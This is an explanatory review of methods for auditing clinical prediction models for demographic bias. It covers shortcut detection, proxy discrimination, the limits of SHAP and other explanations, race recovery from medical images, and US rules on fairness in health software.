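In medical notes, the tool often identified clinical specialty as a more likely shortcut than race or sex. This does not rule out demographic bias, because a model that detected the specialty would often have detected the patient's demographic group too. In that dataset, all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

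G-AUDIT identifies possible shortcuts in a dataset, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on that dataset uses them. It can only test attributes that someone has recorded. A doctor still has to judge each result, because a genuine symptom would also have high utility and high detectability.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, add a test of the trained model. Their tool works on models that classify text. A language model reads examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that can check any text for the pattern. The tool keeps those that are statistically linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. For each remaining pattern, a language model then edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the tool records the change in the classifier's output:

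$$\Delta p = p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited text}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original text})$$

If removing the pattern reliably lowers the probability of the label by more than a small margin, the classifier relies on the pattern. This test applies the logic of a demographic swap test to features that nobody had listed in advance.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried the tool on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The tool found ten suspicious patterns in the training data, of which BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on only six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a label by ten in the data, but neither model used it. Even a strong correlation in the data is therefore poor evidence that a particular model relies on it.

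The tool also examined online comments that people had labelled as toxic or acceptable. Without any demographic labels, it found patterns containing words for six of the eight identity groups in the dataset, but not for men or women. Both models relied on the patterns it found. The tool can find only patterns that a short piece of code can express, so it would miss a writing style, and an edit may change more than the intended pattern. A person checked 100 edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test clinical models, where it would probably be harder to remove a sign of poverty from a doctor's note without changing its medical meaning.

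### What US rules require

US law already requires hospitals to do some of this checking. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation applied the ban to tools that support decisions about patients' care. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Hospitals would not have to look for a tool that predicted costs from past bills alone, although the general ban would still apply to it. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's protections for gender identity, but the case did not concern race.

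A separate 2024 regulation requires vendors of certified health record software to let hospitals see which demographic inputs the predictive tools they supply use, how the developers tried to make the tools fair, and what measures of validity and fairness they have. It does not set a minimum standard of fairness. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on vendors.

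### Causes, missing groups and small numbers

Supporters of explanations reply that an audit can find a gap without finding its cause. Vabalas and colleagues had records for a whole country and still could not explain why their model did worse for people with low pensions. Obermeyer and colleagues did find the cause of the bias they measured, but they had access to the commercial model's inputs, outputs and target, which outside researchers seldom get. A hospital that knows only that its model misses more people in one group may not know whether to change the target, the inputs or the threshold.

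*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanation methods against critics in medicine. Critics such as Ghassemi and Hall also accept that explanations can help investigate a problem. In the opioid treatment study, for example, the group audit found the racial gap in false alarms, and SHAP values then showed that the model was using recorded race. The two sides still disagree, mostly about whether a hospital can treat reassuring explanations as evidence that no such gap exists, and the Finnish results are a strong reason not to treat them that way.

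Audits also depend on records that hospitals may not have. An auditor cannot compare groups if nobody recorded patients' race or income, or tell how many patients the model missed if nobody followed up the unflagged ones. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes one way to deal with missing follow-up. The audit covered two models that identify patients who may be near the end of life, so that doctors can discuss their wishes for care. The auditors asked clinicians to judge which patients were in this group, then compared their judgements with the models' flags. One of the models tended to miss more Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other".

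The auditors had to calculate in advance how many patients they needed, because small groups give unreliable results. Suppose a model flags 67% of the people in need in a group. If an audit includes only 30 such people, chance alone could easily put the measured rate anywhere from about 50% to 84%. With 300 people, the range narrows to about 62% to 72%. A hospital that wants to check uninsured Black women separately from insured ones may need years of records.

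A swap test is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares each patient with herself. If changing only her recorded insurance status removes her flag, the model's flag for her depends on that status, however few similar patients the hospital has treated.

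## Does a low score for a demographic feature mean the model ignores it?

A model's predictions can depend on a patient's group even when the SHAP value for group is zero. The model may rely on a proxy, which gets the SHAP value instead, or it may use group directly, with effects that cancel out when SHAP averages them.

### A proxy in place of the group

Suppose the hospital's developers delete *G* from the invented model and add *W*, which is 1 if the patient missed an appointment in the past year and 0 if not. In each group, *W* equals *G* for 90% of patients, whatever their lab result and whether or not they need care. The model now computes

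$$\text{Score} = 0.10 + 0.40L + 0.20W$$

and the threshold is still 0.45. Missed appointments decide the flag only for borderline patients. In group 1, 90 of the 100 borderline patients missed an appointment and get a flag. In group 0, only 10 do.

| | Flags, group 0 | Flags, group 1 | Missed patients, group 0 | Missed patients, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with *G* | 100 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
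| Model with *W* | 110 | 190 | 45 | 5 |

Deleting the group feature *G* removed only a fifth of the gap. But as with the neighbourhood code, *G* now has no SHAP value, and a demographic swap test changes nobody's score. *W* now has the +0.10 or −0.10 that *G* had before. A reviewer might find that reassuring, since missed appointments seem reasonable for a hospital to consider.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

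Some versions of SHAP would give *G* a value even in the new model. SHAP reveals a patient's features one at a time, and at each step it has to fill in the features it has not yet revealed. *Marginal SHAP* fills them in from patients chosen at random. *Conditional SHAP* fills them in from patients who match this one on the features already revealed. In symbols, the expected score after revealing the set *S* is

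$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \qquad\text{or}\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

where *x* with the subscript *S* stands for this patient's revealed values and *X* for values drawn from the population. The two versions agree when the features are independent, as the lab result and the group were in the original example. They disagree when features are correlated.

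The formula does not contain *G*, but conditional SHAP can still give *G* a nonzero value. For a patient with *G* = *W* = 1, marginal SHAP gives zero to *G* and 0.10 to *W*, because revealing *G* never changes the expected score. Under conditional SHAP, revealing *G* first raises the chance that the patient missed an appointment from 0.5 to 0.9. That raises the expected score by 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08, and revealing *W* then adds the remaining 0.02. Revealing *W* first adds 0.10, and revealing *G* then adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.04 to *G* and 0.06 to *W*.

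Lundberg and Lee's proof that SHAP is unique applies only once someone has chosen how to fill in the missing features, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these versions over another. Sundararajan and Najmi make this point in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), which lists several Shapley values for the same prediction.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP should depend on the purpose. They describe marginal SHAP as true to the model and conditional SHAP as true to the data. In one test, they trained a linear model on US health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, and marginal SHAP gave it a score of zero. Conditional SHAP gave it some credit because it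 is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature its developers had excluded, though they add that checking correlations could also reveal it.

Marginal SHAP values worked better than conditional ones for finding out how to change a prediction. Using data from a lending website, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and then set the top features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional one assigned importance to features that had little or no effect on the model's output. Conditional values were better for learning about the data. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the conditional ranking found more of the 40.

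A patient who wants to contest the hospital's formula therefore needs marginal values, while conditional values are more useful to an auditor looking for proxies. But the auditor needs a record of each patient's group, because if she leaves *G* off the list of features, *W* gets the whole 0.10 under conditional SHAP too.

### What conditional SHAP confuses

Conditional SHAP reveals the proxy because it splits credit between correlated features, but this also makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the demographic feature directly or through a proxy. The table gives the values for the patient with *G* = *W* = 1 under the original model and the new one.

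| Formula uses | Method | SHAP value of *G* | SHAP value of *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | marginal | 0.10 | 0 |
| *W* | marginal | 0 | 0.10 |
| *G* | conditional | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| *W* | conditional | 0.04 | 0.06 |

If *W* matched *G* for every patient, the two formulas would give every real patient the same score. Conditional SHAP would then give each input 0.05 under either formula, while marginal SHAP would still give the whole 0.10 to *G* under one formula and to *W* under the other.

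*Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) shows how sharing credit between correlated features can hide direct discrimination. It describes a hypothetical model that recommends a treatment to men and not to women, in a population where men are more often eligible for surgery. Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to sex. Conditional SHAP gives some of it to eligibility, which the model never uses, so the model looks fairer than it is.

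Conditional SHAP can also suggest a difference in treatment where there is none. The new hospital model gives the same score to two patients from different groups who have the same lab result and have both missed an appointment. But *G* has a conditional value of +0.04 for the patient in group 1 and −0.04 for the patient in group 0, because missing an appointment is common in one group and rare in the other.

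If the groups differed in health, *G* would get a nonzero conditional value even in a model that used only the lab result. If the average of *L* were 0.40 in group 1 and 0.20 in group 0, *G* would get 0.02 for everyone in group 1. An auditor would need other evidence to decide whether that value came from a proxy or from real illness.

Many reviewers will see marginal values without knowing it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but Chen and colleagues point out that they approximated these with marginal ones in practice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes marginal values as much simpler to estimate. A hospital that receives a SHAP report should therefore ask which kind of value it contains before interpreting a zero for race.

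### A definition of proxy use

Both versions of SHAP divide up a score, and neither tests whether an input is acting as a proxy. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, proposed a definition that does. A model has *proxy use* of a demographic feature if some step in its calculation is strongly associated with the feature and also influences the output. For a step with result *X* and a demographic feature *Z*, the association is

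$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

where *H* is uncertainty. The association is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. To measure influence, an auditor takes one person at random, replaces the result of the step with another random person's result, and records how often the output changes. The auditor chooses a minimum for each measure, ε for association and δ for influence, and the model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if a step reaches both.

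In the hospital model, *W* has an association of 0.36 with group. Its influence on the flag is 0.10, because 20% of patients are borderline and randomly replacing *W* changes its value half the time. An auditor who set minimums of 0.05 for association and influence, for example, would find the proxy.

The definition excludes inputs that merely contain information about race. Suppose a bank lends only in certain zip codes, chosen in a way that has nothing to do with race. Someone could work out an applicant's likely race from the full zip code, but the bank's rule doesn't use the zip code that way, so the rule doesn't count as proxy use.

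The definition does cover a bank that hides what it is doing. In another example from Datta and colleagues, a bank uses zip codes to favour White applicants, but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably say no. Approvals are no longer associated with race, so comparing approval rates would reveal no disparity. But one step in the calculation still predicts race and affects who gets a loan.

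To find that step, an auditor has to see the calculation. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition can satisfy four reasonable conditions if it considers only how a model's outputs depend on its inputs:

- Using the demographic feature directly counts as proxy use.
- Replacing an input with something that predicts it perfectly does not make proxy use disappear.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
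- A model whose inputs are all independent of the feature has no proxy use.

A proxy's effect can cancel out when someone rewrites the calculation as a single function. Datta and colleagues therefore defined proxy use by the steps of the program, so an outside auditor who can only submit cases and read scores cannot fully apply their test.

They tried it on a decision tree that predicted income from census data, as a bank might do when deciding on loans. They had removed gender from the inputs, but the tree's first question was about relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". They left it to a person to judge whether a proxy is acceptable, since the law sometimes allows one.

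### Many weak inputs that form a strong proxy

The program that Datta and colleagues wrote could miss a proxy spread over many inputs, each with a weak effect. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solved this problem for linear models. They allow a proxy to be any combination of the model's terms, with each term included in full, in part or not at all:

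$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

Each β is the model's weight on an input, and each α is the fraction of that term included in the combination. The association is the squared correlation between *P* and the demographic feature. The influence is the variance of *P* divided by the variance of the model's output. For the hospital score, the term 0.20*W* has an association of 0.64 and an influence of 0.28. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting the minimum for either association or influence much above 0.05.

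They searched for proxies in a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities. They had removed the inputs that directly measured race, which left 90. The input most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73, but a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. Someone who checked the inputs one at a time, or read down a ranking of their SHAP values, would have underestimated how much information about race the model used. Deleting the input most closely associated with race would not have helped much, because the others could supply similar information.

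By contrast, Yeom and colleagues found only weak proxy use in a score that Chicago police used to estimate a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. They did not have the formula, so they fitted a linear model to the scores of 290,085 people. No combination of the model's eight inputs had both an association with race above about 0.04 and an influence above 0.05. Much of the weak proxy use came from gang membership. Removing demographic features can therefore work reasonably well when a model has few inputs, but a modern hospital record has thousands.

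### Recovering race from images and vital signs

The inputs to a clinical model can contain demographic information that no doctor would notice. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally think is impossible. The networks ranked pairs of patients correctly by race 91–99% of the time with X-rays, 87–96% with chest CT scans and 81% with mammograms.

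Gichoya and colleagues found no obvious explanation for how the networks identified race from X-rays. Body mass index alone gave 55%, barely better than chance. A model with age, sex, disease and body build reached only 65%, compared with over 95% for the images. The information was spread across the images. The networks did about as well after the researchers removed any single square of a three-by-three grid, and one square was usually enough to identify race. They still did better than chance when the regions that heatmaps had marked as important were covered. A heatmap would therefore be a poor way to show that a diagnosis depends on such widespread information.

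Later studies found that the strength of the signal varies. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, researchers predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well between hospitals, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients at a New York health system. On the same scale, where 50% is chance, predictions of race averaged 66% across 25 organs, ranging from 53% for the pancreas to 79% for skin.

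Ordinary measurements carry some of the same information. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen from the first day of intensive care. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their model ranked pairs correctly by race 74% of the time. The most informative input was oxygen measured by a clip on the finger, whose readings skin colour can affect. With finger readings the figure was 72%, but with oxygen measured from arterial blood it fell to 60%. (Both versions also included heart and breathing rates.)

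Deleting race from such a model leaves some information about race in the oxygen readings. But keeping race as an input might make the predictions more accurate, because the model could use it to correct a misleading reading. Race would then have a nonzero SHAP value even if it had no link to the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to variables with no statistical association with the outcome. Whether a feature's value is zero or above zero is therefore only weak evidence about bias.

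### Does the model use what it could recover?

Networks that predict race from scans are trained for that purpose. A network trained to diagnose disease may never use the same information, and researchers disagree about how often such networks do. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) warned that if signs of race are easier to extract than signs of disease, a model is very likely to learn to use race as a shortcut for predicting disease.

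For chest X-rays, the evidence since then is fairly reassuring. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that models trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that learning the disease added little racial information, if any. The evidence on brain scans is less reassuring. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes earlier work by the same researchers, which concluded that models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease relied on sex and race. That work compared heatmaps for the disease with heatmaps for sex and race, which is a less direct test than changing the demographic information and measuring the effect.

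*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) used six large networks that turn a retinal photograph or chest X-ray into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier then uses to detect disease. Sharma removed the parts of those numbers that most directly encoded age and sex, then retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 9 percentage points on the scale used above.

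That fall has two possible explanations. The classifier may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased because disease is more common in older people. Or glaucoma and ageing may change the eye in similar ways, so that removing the signs of age also removed signs of glaucoma. To test which was right, Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age was within two years. (One dataset was too small for this, so its 79 pairs were matched only on age.) Among these pairs, age and sex could no longer help predict the disease. Removing the signs of age and sex now lowered accuracy by no more than half a point, the smallest effect the test could detect. Accuracy should still have fallen if the signs of disease overlapped much with the signs of age. The classifiers had therefore probably been using age and sex as shortcuts.

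Sharma did not test race. The study also found that training one of the networks further on a small glaucoma dataset nearly doubled the link between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes but left accuracy unchanged, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the change.

### Effects that cancel out

The second way to get a misleading zero does not need a proxy. Suppose *G* and *W* are now independent, so that missed appointments carry no information about group, and a quarter of patients have each combination. A different model gives these risks:

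| *G* | *W* | Risk | SHAP value of *G* | SHAP value of *W* | Risk after swapping *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.10 |

The average risk is 0.30. For the patient in the first row, revealing *G* first lowers the expected risk to 0.20, the average for group 1. Revealing *W* first also lowers it to 0.20, and then revealing *G* raises it to 0.30. *G* therefore contributes −0.10 in one order and +0.10 in the other, which average to a SHAP value of zero. But if the patient belonged to group 0 and nothing else changed, her risk would be 0.10 instead of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.25, changing only her group would change whether she is flagged.

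Conditional SHAP also gives zero, because the features are independent. *G*'s SHAP value is zero for every patient who missed an appointment, which is half the population, even though swapping *G* changes each of these patients' risk by 0.20.

SHAP interaction values would show the problem. They split the zero for *G* into −0.10 for group alone and +0.10 for group combined with missed appointments. Averaging everyone's absolute SHAP values would also help, because *G* would get 0.10. Neither would help a doctor who has only the standard explanation for her patient.

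Ter-Minassian and colleagues state that a demographic feature must have a marginal SHAP value of zero if changing it never changes the model's output, but that a value of zero does not guarantee that changing the feature would have no effect. They give the example of a model that approves only men who are eligible for surgery. In a dataset that contains only men, sex has a value of zero for everybody because there are no women to compare them with.

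### How often a zero can mislead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that users of flexible models have no general guarantee of avoiding examples like these, even if they are unusual. The theorem covers every attribution method that, like SHAP, is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is *linear* if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

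Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a model's output changes when a patient's age moves a few years up or down. She has two hypotheses, that the output stays flat and that it changes in some particular way, and only the SHAP value to choose between them. *Specificity* is her chance of correctly accepting that the output is flat, and *sensitivity* is her chance of correctly detecting the change. Each is for the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. Whatever rule she uses,

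$$\text{Specificity} \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and so does exactly as well as this limit allows.

SHAP compares a 60-year-old with patients of other ages, so her SHAP value for age depends on how the model treats people of 30 or 80. Changing the model at those ages can change her SHAP value without changing the model's behaviour near 60. Bilodeau and colleagues used this to prove that for any behaviour near 60 and any SHAP value, some model has both. Her SHAP value for age can be large even if the model's predictions don't change with age near 60, or zero even if they change sharply there.

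The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must have a range of values around the patient's own, and some of the comparison data must lie outside that range. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the theorem for continuous features and say the same argument works for features with more than a few distinct values. Second, the model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and SHAP recovers a linear model's behaviour correctly.

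Trained models might not behave as badly as the worst-case models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, none of them clinical. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained predictions for 20 test examples.

The experiment on spurious features tested whether the size of a feature's attribution could predict whether the model was sensitive to that feature. Each feature was moved up and down on its own by as much as 10% of its range, and the model counted as sensitive to it if the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. SHAP did about as well as random guessing on almost all the datasets. Methods that use only small changes near the example, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

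These results are a strong reason not to treat a small SHAP value for age or income as evidence that small changes in that feature would not affect the prediction. They are weaker evidence about large changes, such as from age 30 to 80, which the experiments did not test. The experiments also left out categorical features, which is how race, sex and insurance status are usually recorded.

### Changing the input directly

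Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, an auditor can try many values of it and see whether the output changes. If the output cannot change faster than some known rate *K*, the chance of detecting a change of at least ε within a distance δ, using *n* random trials, is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{K\delta}\right)^n$$

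and the test never raises a false alarm. (Here ε and δ are sizes of change, not the minimums for proxy use.) With *K* = 1, five trials would give a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when one feature moves by up to 5%. The number of trials grows very quickly if several features can move together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000, which a computer can still manage for most clinical models.

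An input with only two values is much easier to test. If a hospital records insurance as yes or no, one swap covers every change to that input. In the example where the effects cancelled, swapping *G* shows that the first patient's risk depends on it, whatever the SHAP value. If the hospital records race in five categories, the test takes four swaps for each patient. If the score stays the same every time, the model does not rely directly on recorded race for that patient.

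Swapping the group still cannot reveal a proxy. In the model with missed appointments, an auditor could swap *W* instead, but she would recognise it as a proxy only if she knew that it matches group for 90% of patients. A chest X-ray may have no single input to swap.

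## How much do local explanations prove about other patients?

A SHAP value of zero can mislead a doctor about the patient it describes. Reviewers often also want to use one patient's explanation to judge how the model treats other people. If insurance status had no influence on one patient's score, they would like to conclude that it has none for similar patients. Günther and colleagues worked out when an explanation supports such a conclusion.

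### What an explanation rules out

Their method is a process of elimination. A reader starts with the set *F* of all the models she considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. She discards every model that would give the patient a different score from the one the patient received. Then she discards those that would give the right score but a different explanation. If *f* is the hospital's model, *x₀* is the patient and $\mathcal{E}$ is the explanation method, the models left after each step are

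$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in F_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

The explanation is *informative* if this last step narrows what the model could predict for other people. Formally, for a random sample *S* of other patients,

$$\Pr\left(F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

where the subscript *S* means all the patterns of scores that the remaining models could give to the patients in the sample. There must be some chance that the explanation makes a pattern impossible that the patient's score alone would have allowed.

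An explanation counts as informative if it restricts the model's predictions even in a tiny region around the patient. Günther and colleagues stress that such an explanation may still be useless in practice. Some explanations don't meet even this low standard. For example, one that only repeats the patient's score is true, but it doesn't rule out any possible predictions for other patients.

The *gradient*, the rate at which the score changes as each input moves slightly, also fails, though less obviously. A decision tree's score changes in steps, so its gradient is zero for practically every patient. A reader who learns that the gradient is zero for one patient can eliminate trees with a step exactly at that patient's values. But moving the step very slightly in any of those trees would leave the scores of the other patients in any sample unchanged, so the reader has learned nothing about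 them.

### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a hospital measures a lab reading *L* so precisely that no other patient has exactly the same reading as the one whose score it explains. Readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in two groups of equal size. A group-blind model computes

$$\text{Score} = 0.20 + 0.50L$$

A group-based model starts from the same formula. For patients in group 1, it then adds 0.10 if the reading is below 0.5 and subtracts 0.10 otherwise. For patients in group 0, it does the reverse. It does not adjust the score for either group when the reading is exactly 0.7.

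| Patient | Group-blind model | Group-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, reading 0.7 (the explained patient) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Group 0, reading 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Group 1, reading 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Group 0, reading 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Group 1, reading 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Both models have an average score of 0.45, and both give the explained patient SHAP values of 0.10 for the lab reading and zero for group. In the group-based model, the additions and subtractions cancel within each group, so learning her group does not change the expected score. A demographic swap test would not change her score either, but it would change every other patient's score in the group-based model by 0.20.

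A reader who knew the model was linear could rule out the group-based model, because in a linear model a SHAP value of zero for group means group has no weight. Without that knowledge, she can't use this patient's score and explanation to tell the two models apart. The exception at 0.7 is contrived, and training would be very unlikely to produce it. The proofs by Günther and colleagues use small exceptions of the same kind.

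### Results for four kinds of explanation

The table summarises the main results. "Flexible models" are those with no known limit on their complexity, such as decision trees of any depth.

| Explanation | Informative for flexible models? | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | A known limit on how fast the gradient changes |
| SHAP | No | A known limit on the depth of the tree |
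| Anchor with exceptions | No | A known limit on the depth of the tree |
| Anchor without exceptions | Yes | |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | No | A known limit on the depth of the tree |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | Yes | |

A gradient is informative about other patients if the provider guarantees that it stays nearly the same for everyone within a stated distance of the patient. Knowing that the model is almost linear is not enough, because a fluctuation too small to matter to anyone's score can still give the gradient any value at one point. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), which applies the framework to counterfactuals, similarly notes that explanations tend to be informative where they vary little within a region.

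A patient's SHAP values depend on the model's average score and on its scores for cases that share at least one value with the patient. If every input is continuous, a random sample of other patients contains no such cases. A deep tree can therefore give the people in the sample any scores without changing the patient's SHAP values, as long as it adjusts its scores elsewhere to keep the average the same. The same is true of additive models whose curves can have any number of steps. SHAP recovers the exact height of each curve at the patient's own value, but the height at a blood pressure of 142.3 does not determine the height at 142.4.

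Hospital records are rarely so precise, because they contain many yes-or-no answers and whole numbers that patients share. The first hospital example, with three lab results and two groups, had only six kinds of patient. SHAP values give the average score, 0.32, which rules out every set of six scores with a different average. But Günther and colleagues show that correlation between inputs can remove even this kind of information. If two inputs always match and the reader already knows the average, SHAP values may add nothing, because they also depend on the model's scores for combinations that no real patient has.

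An *anchor* is a rule such as "patients with a lab reading above 0.8 get a flag", together with the share of those patients for whom it holds. Under the framework, an explanation is informative only if it lets a reader rule something out with certainty. An anchor that holds for 99% of these patients is therefore uninformative for flexible models, because the exceptions could include any particular patients the reader cares about. It is still quite informative in the ordinary sense, since a patient picked at random from those above 0.8 has a 99% chance of a flag. Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions to future work, and accept that uninformative explanations can still help people explore data or find bugs.

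An ordinary counterfactual search finds one case that gets a different decision. In a shallow tree, people close to that case would usually get the new decision too. In a more complicated model, a slight difference from that case may reverse the decision, so a rejected applicant who came very close to the suggested income could be rejected again.

If the search is guaranteed to find the nearest such case, everyone closer to the patient must have the patient's original decision. Most search programs don't come with that guarantee. Even when they do, changing the patient's group may move them outside the region it covers, as it did for the borderline patient in group 1 of the first hospital example.

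### Adding more explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that, for flexible models, their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations of randomly chosen patients, even thousands. For anchors, this requires that the rules do not overlap. Each explanation constrains the model only in places that a flexible model can treat as exceptions, and such a model can make any number of exceptions.

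This matters less for a hospital reviewing past decisions than for one predicting how the model will treat new patients. Averages and summary plots of SHAP values still accurately describe the patients they cover. The theorem shows only that a reader can't use them to rule out anything about the next patient with certainty.

Certainty is also more than most audits need. Suppose an auditor runs a demographic swap test on 300 randomly chosen patients and no flag changes. If the flag depended on group for at least 1% of patients, the chance of such a clean result would be at most

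$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

She still cannot rule out that the next patient's flag depends on group, but she can be fairly confident that few flags do. This reasoning works however complicated the model is, but it supports conclusions only about the quantity she measured. If she had instead found 300 SHAP values of zero, she could use them to predict other patients' SHAP values, but not whether swapping a patient's group would change the flag.

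### Checking explanations from outside

All this assumes that the explanations are correct. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that providers can select or distort the explanations they release. Patients or rejected applicants might respond by pooling the decisions and explanations they received to check whether they are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many people this would take in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*.

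They define a local explanation as a region *R* around a person *x* and a simple rule *g* that should match the model inside it. An anchor has this form already. LIME and gradients imply it, with a linear rule that holds near the person. The error of one explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

$$L(x) = \Pr\left[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\right]$$

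The auditor chooses a threshold γ for an unacceptable error and tries to estimate what share of explanations reach it. She sees the data, decisions and explanations for *n* randomly chosen people but cannot run her own cases through the model.

How many people she needs depends on the *locality* of the explanations, which is the share of the population inside the smallest region:

$$\lambda = \inf_x \Pr\left[x' \in R_x\right]$$

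A rule can be tested only on patients it covers. In the first hospital example, the rule "flag anyone with a high lab result" covers 200 of the 1,000 patients, so a random sample of 100 would include about 20 people to test it on. If a rule covers only one patient in 1,000, a sample of 100 will usually contain nobody else it applies to, and a false rule will look as good as a true one.

Regions shrink quickly as inputs are added. If a region includes a tenth of patients on each input and the inputs are independent, it covers one patient in 1,000 with three inputs. With ten, it covers one in 10 billion, which is less than one person worldwide.

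Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method and any small λ, there are a model and a set of explanations that defeat it. The method has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate if the number of people is at most

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\max(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)\,\lambda^{1-c_1\max(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)}}$$

Here ε₁ is the tolerance on the error threshold, ε₂ is the tolerance on the estimated share, and *c₀* and *c₁* are constants. When the tolerances are small, the number of people needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also describe a method that does succeed, with a sample of about

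$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}\right)$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithms as well as constants. Halving the smallest region doubles the second term.

With tolerances of 0.01 and the constants from the proof, a sample of about 73,000 people would not be enough for regions that cover one person in a billion. For regions that cover one person in a trillion, about 42 million people would not be enough. The true requirement could be far higher.

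Regions this small can be unavoidable. In one artificial example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives people on the middle sphere a different decision from everyone else. For someone on the outer sphere, a linear rule must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or cover no more than $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of images to be about as local. Short rules for hospital tables are much easier to check, and the standard program for finding anchors searches for ones that cover large regions.

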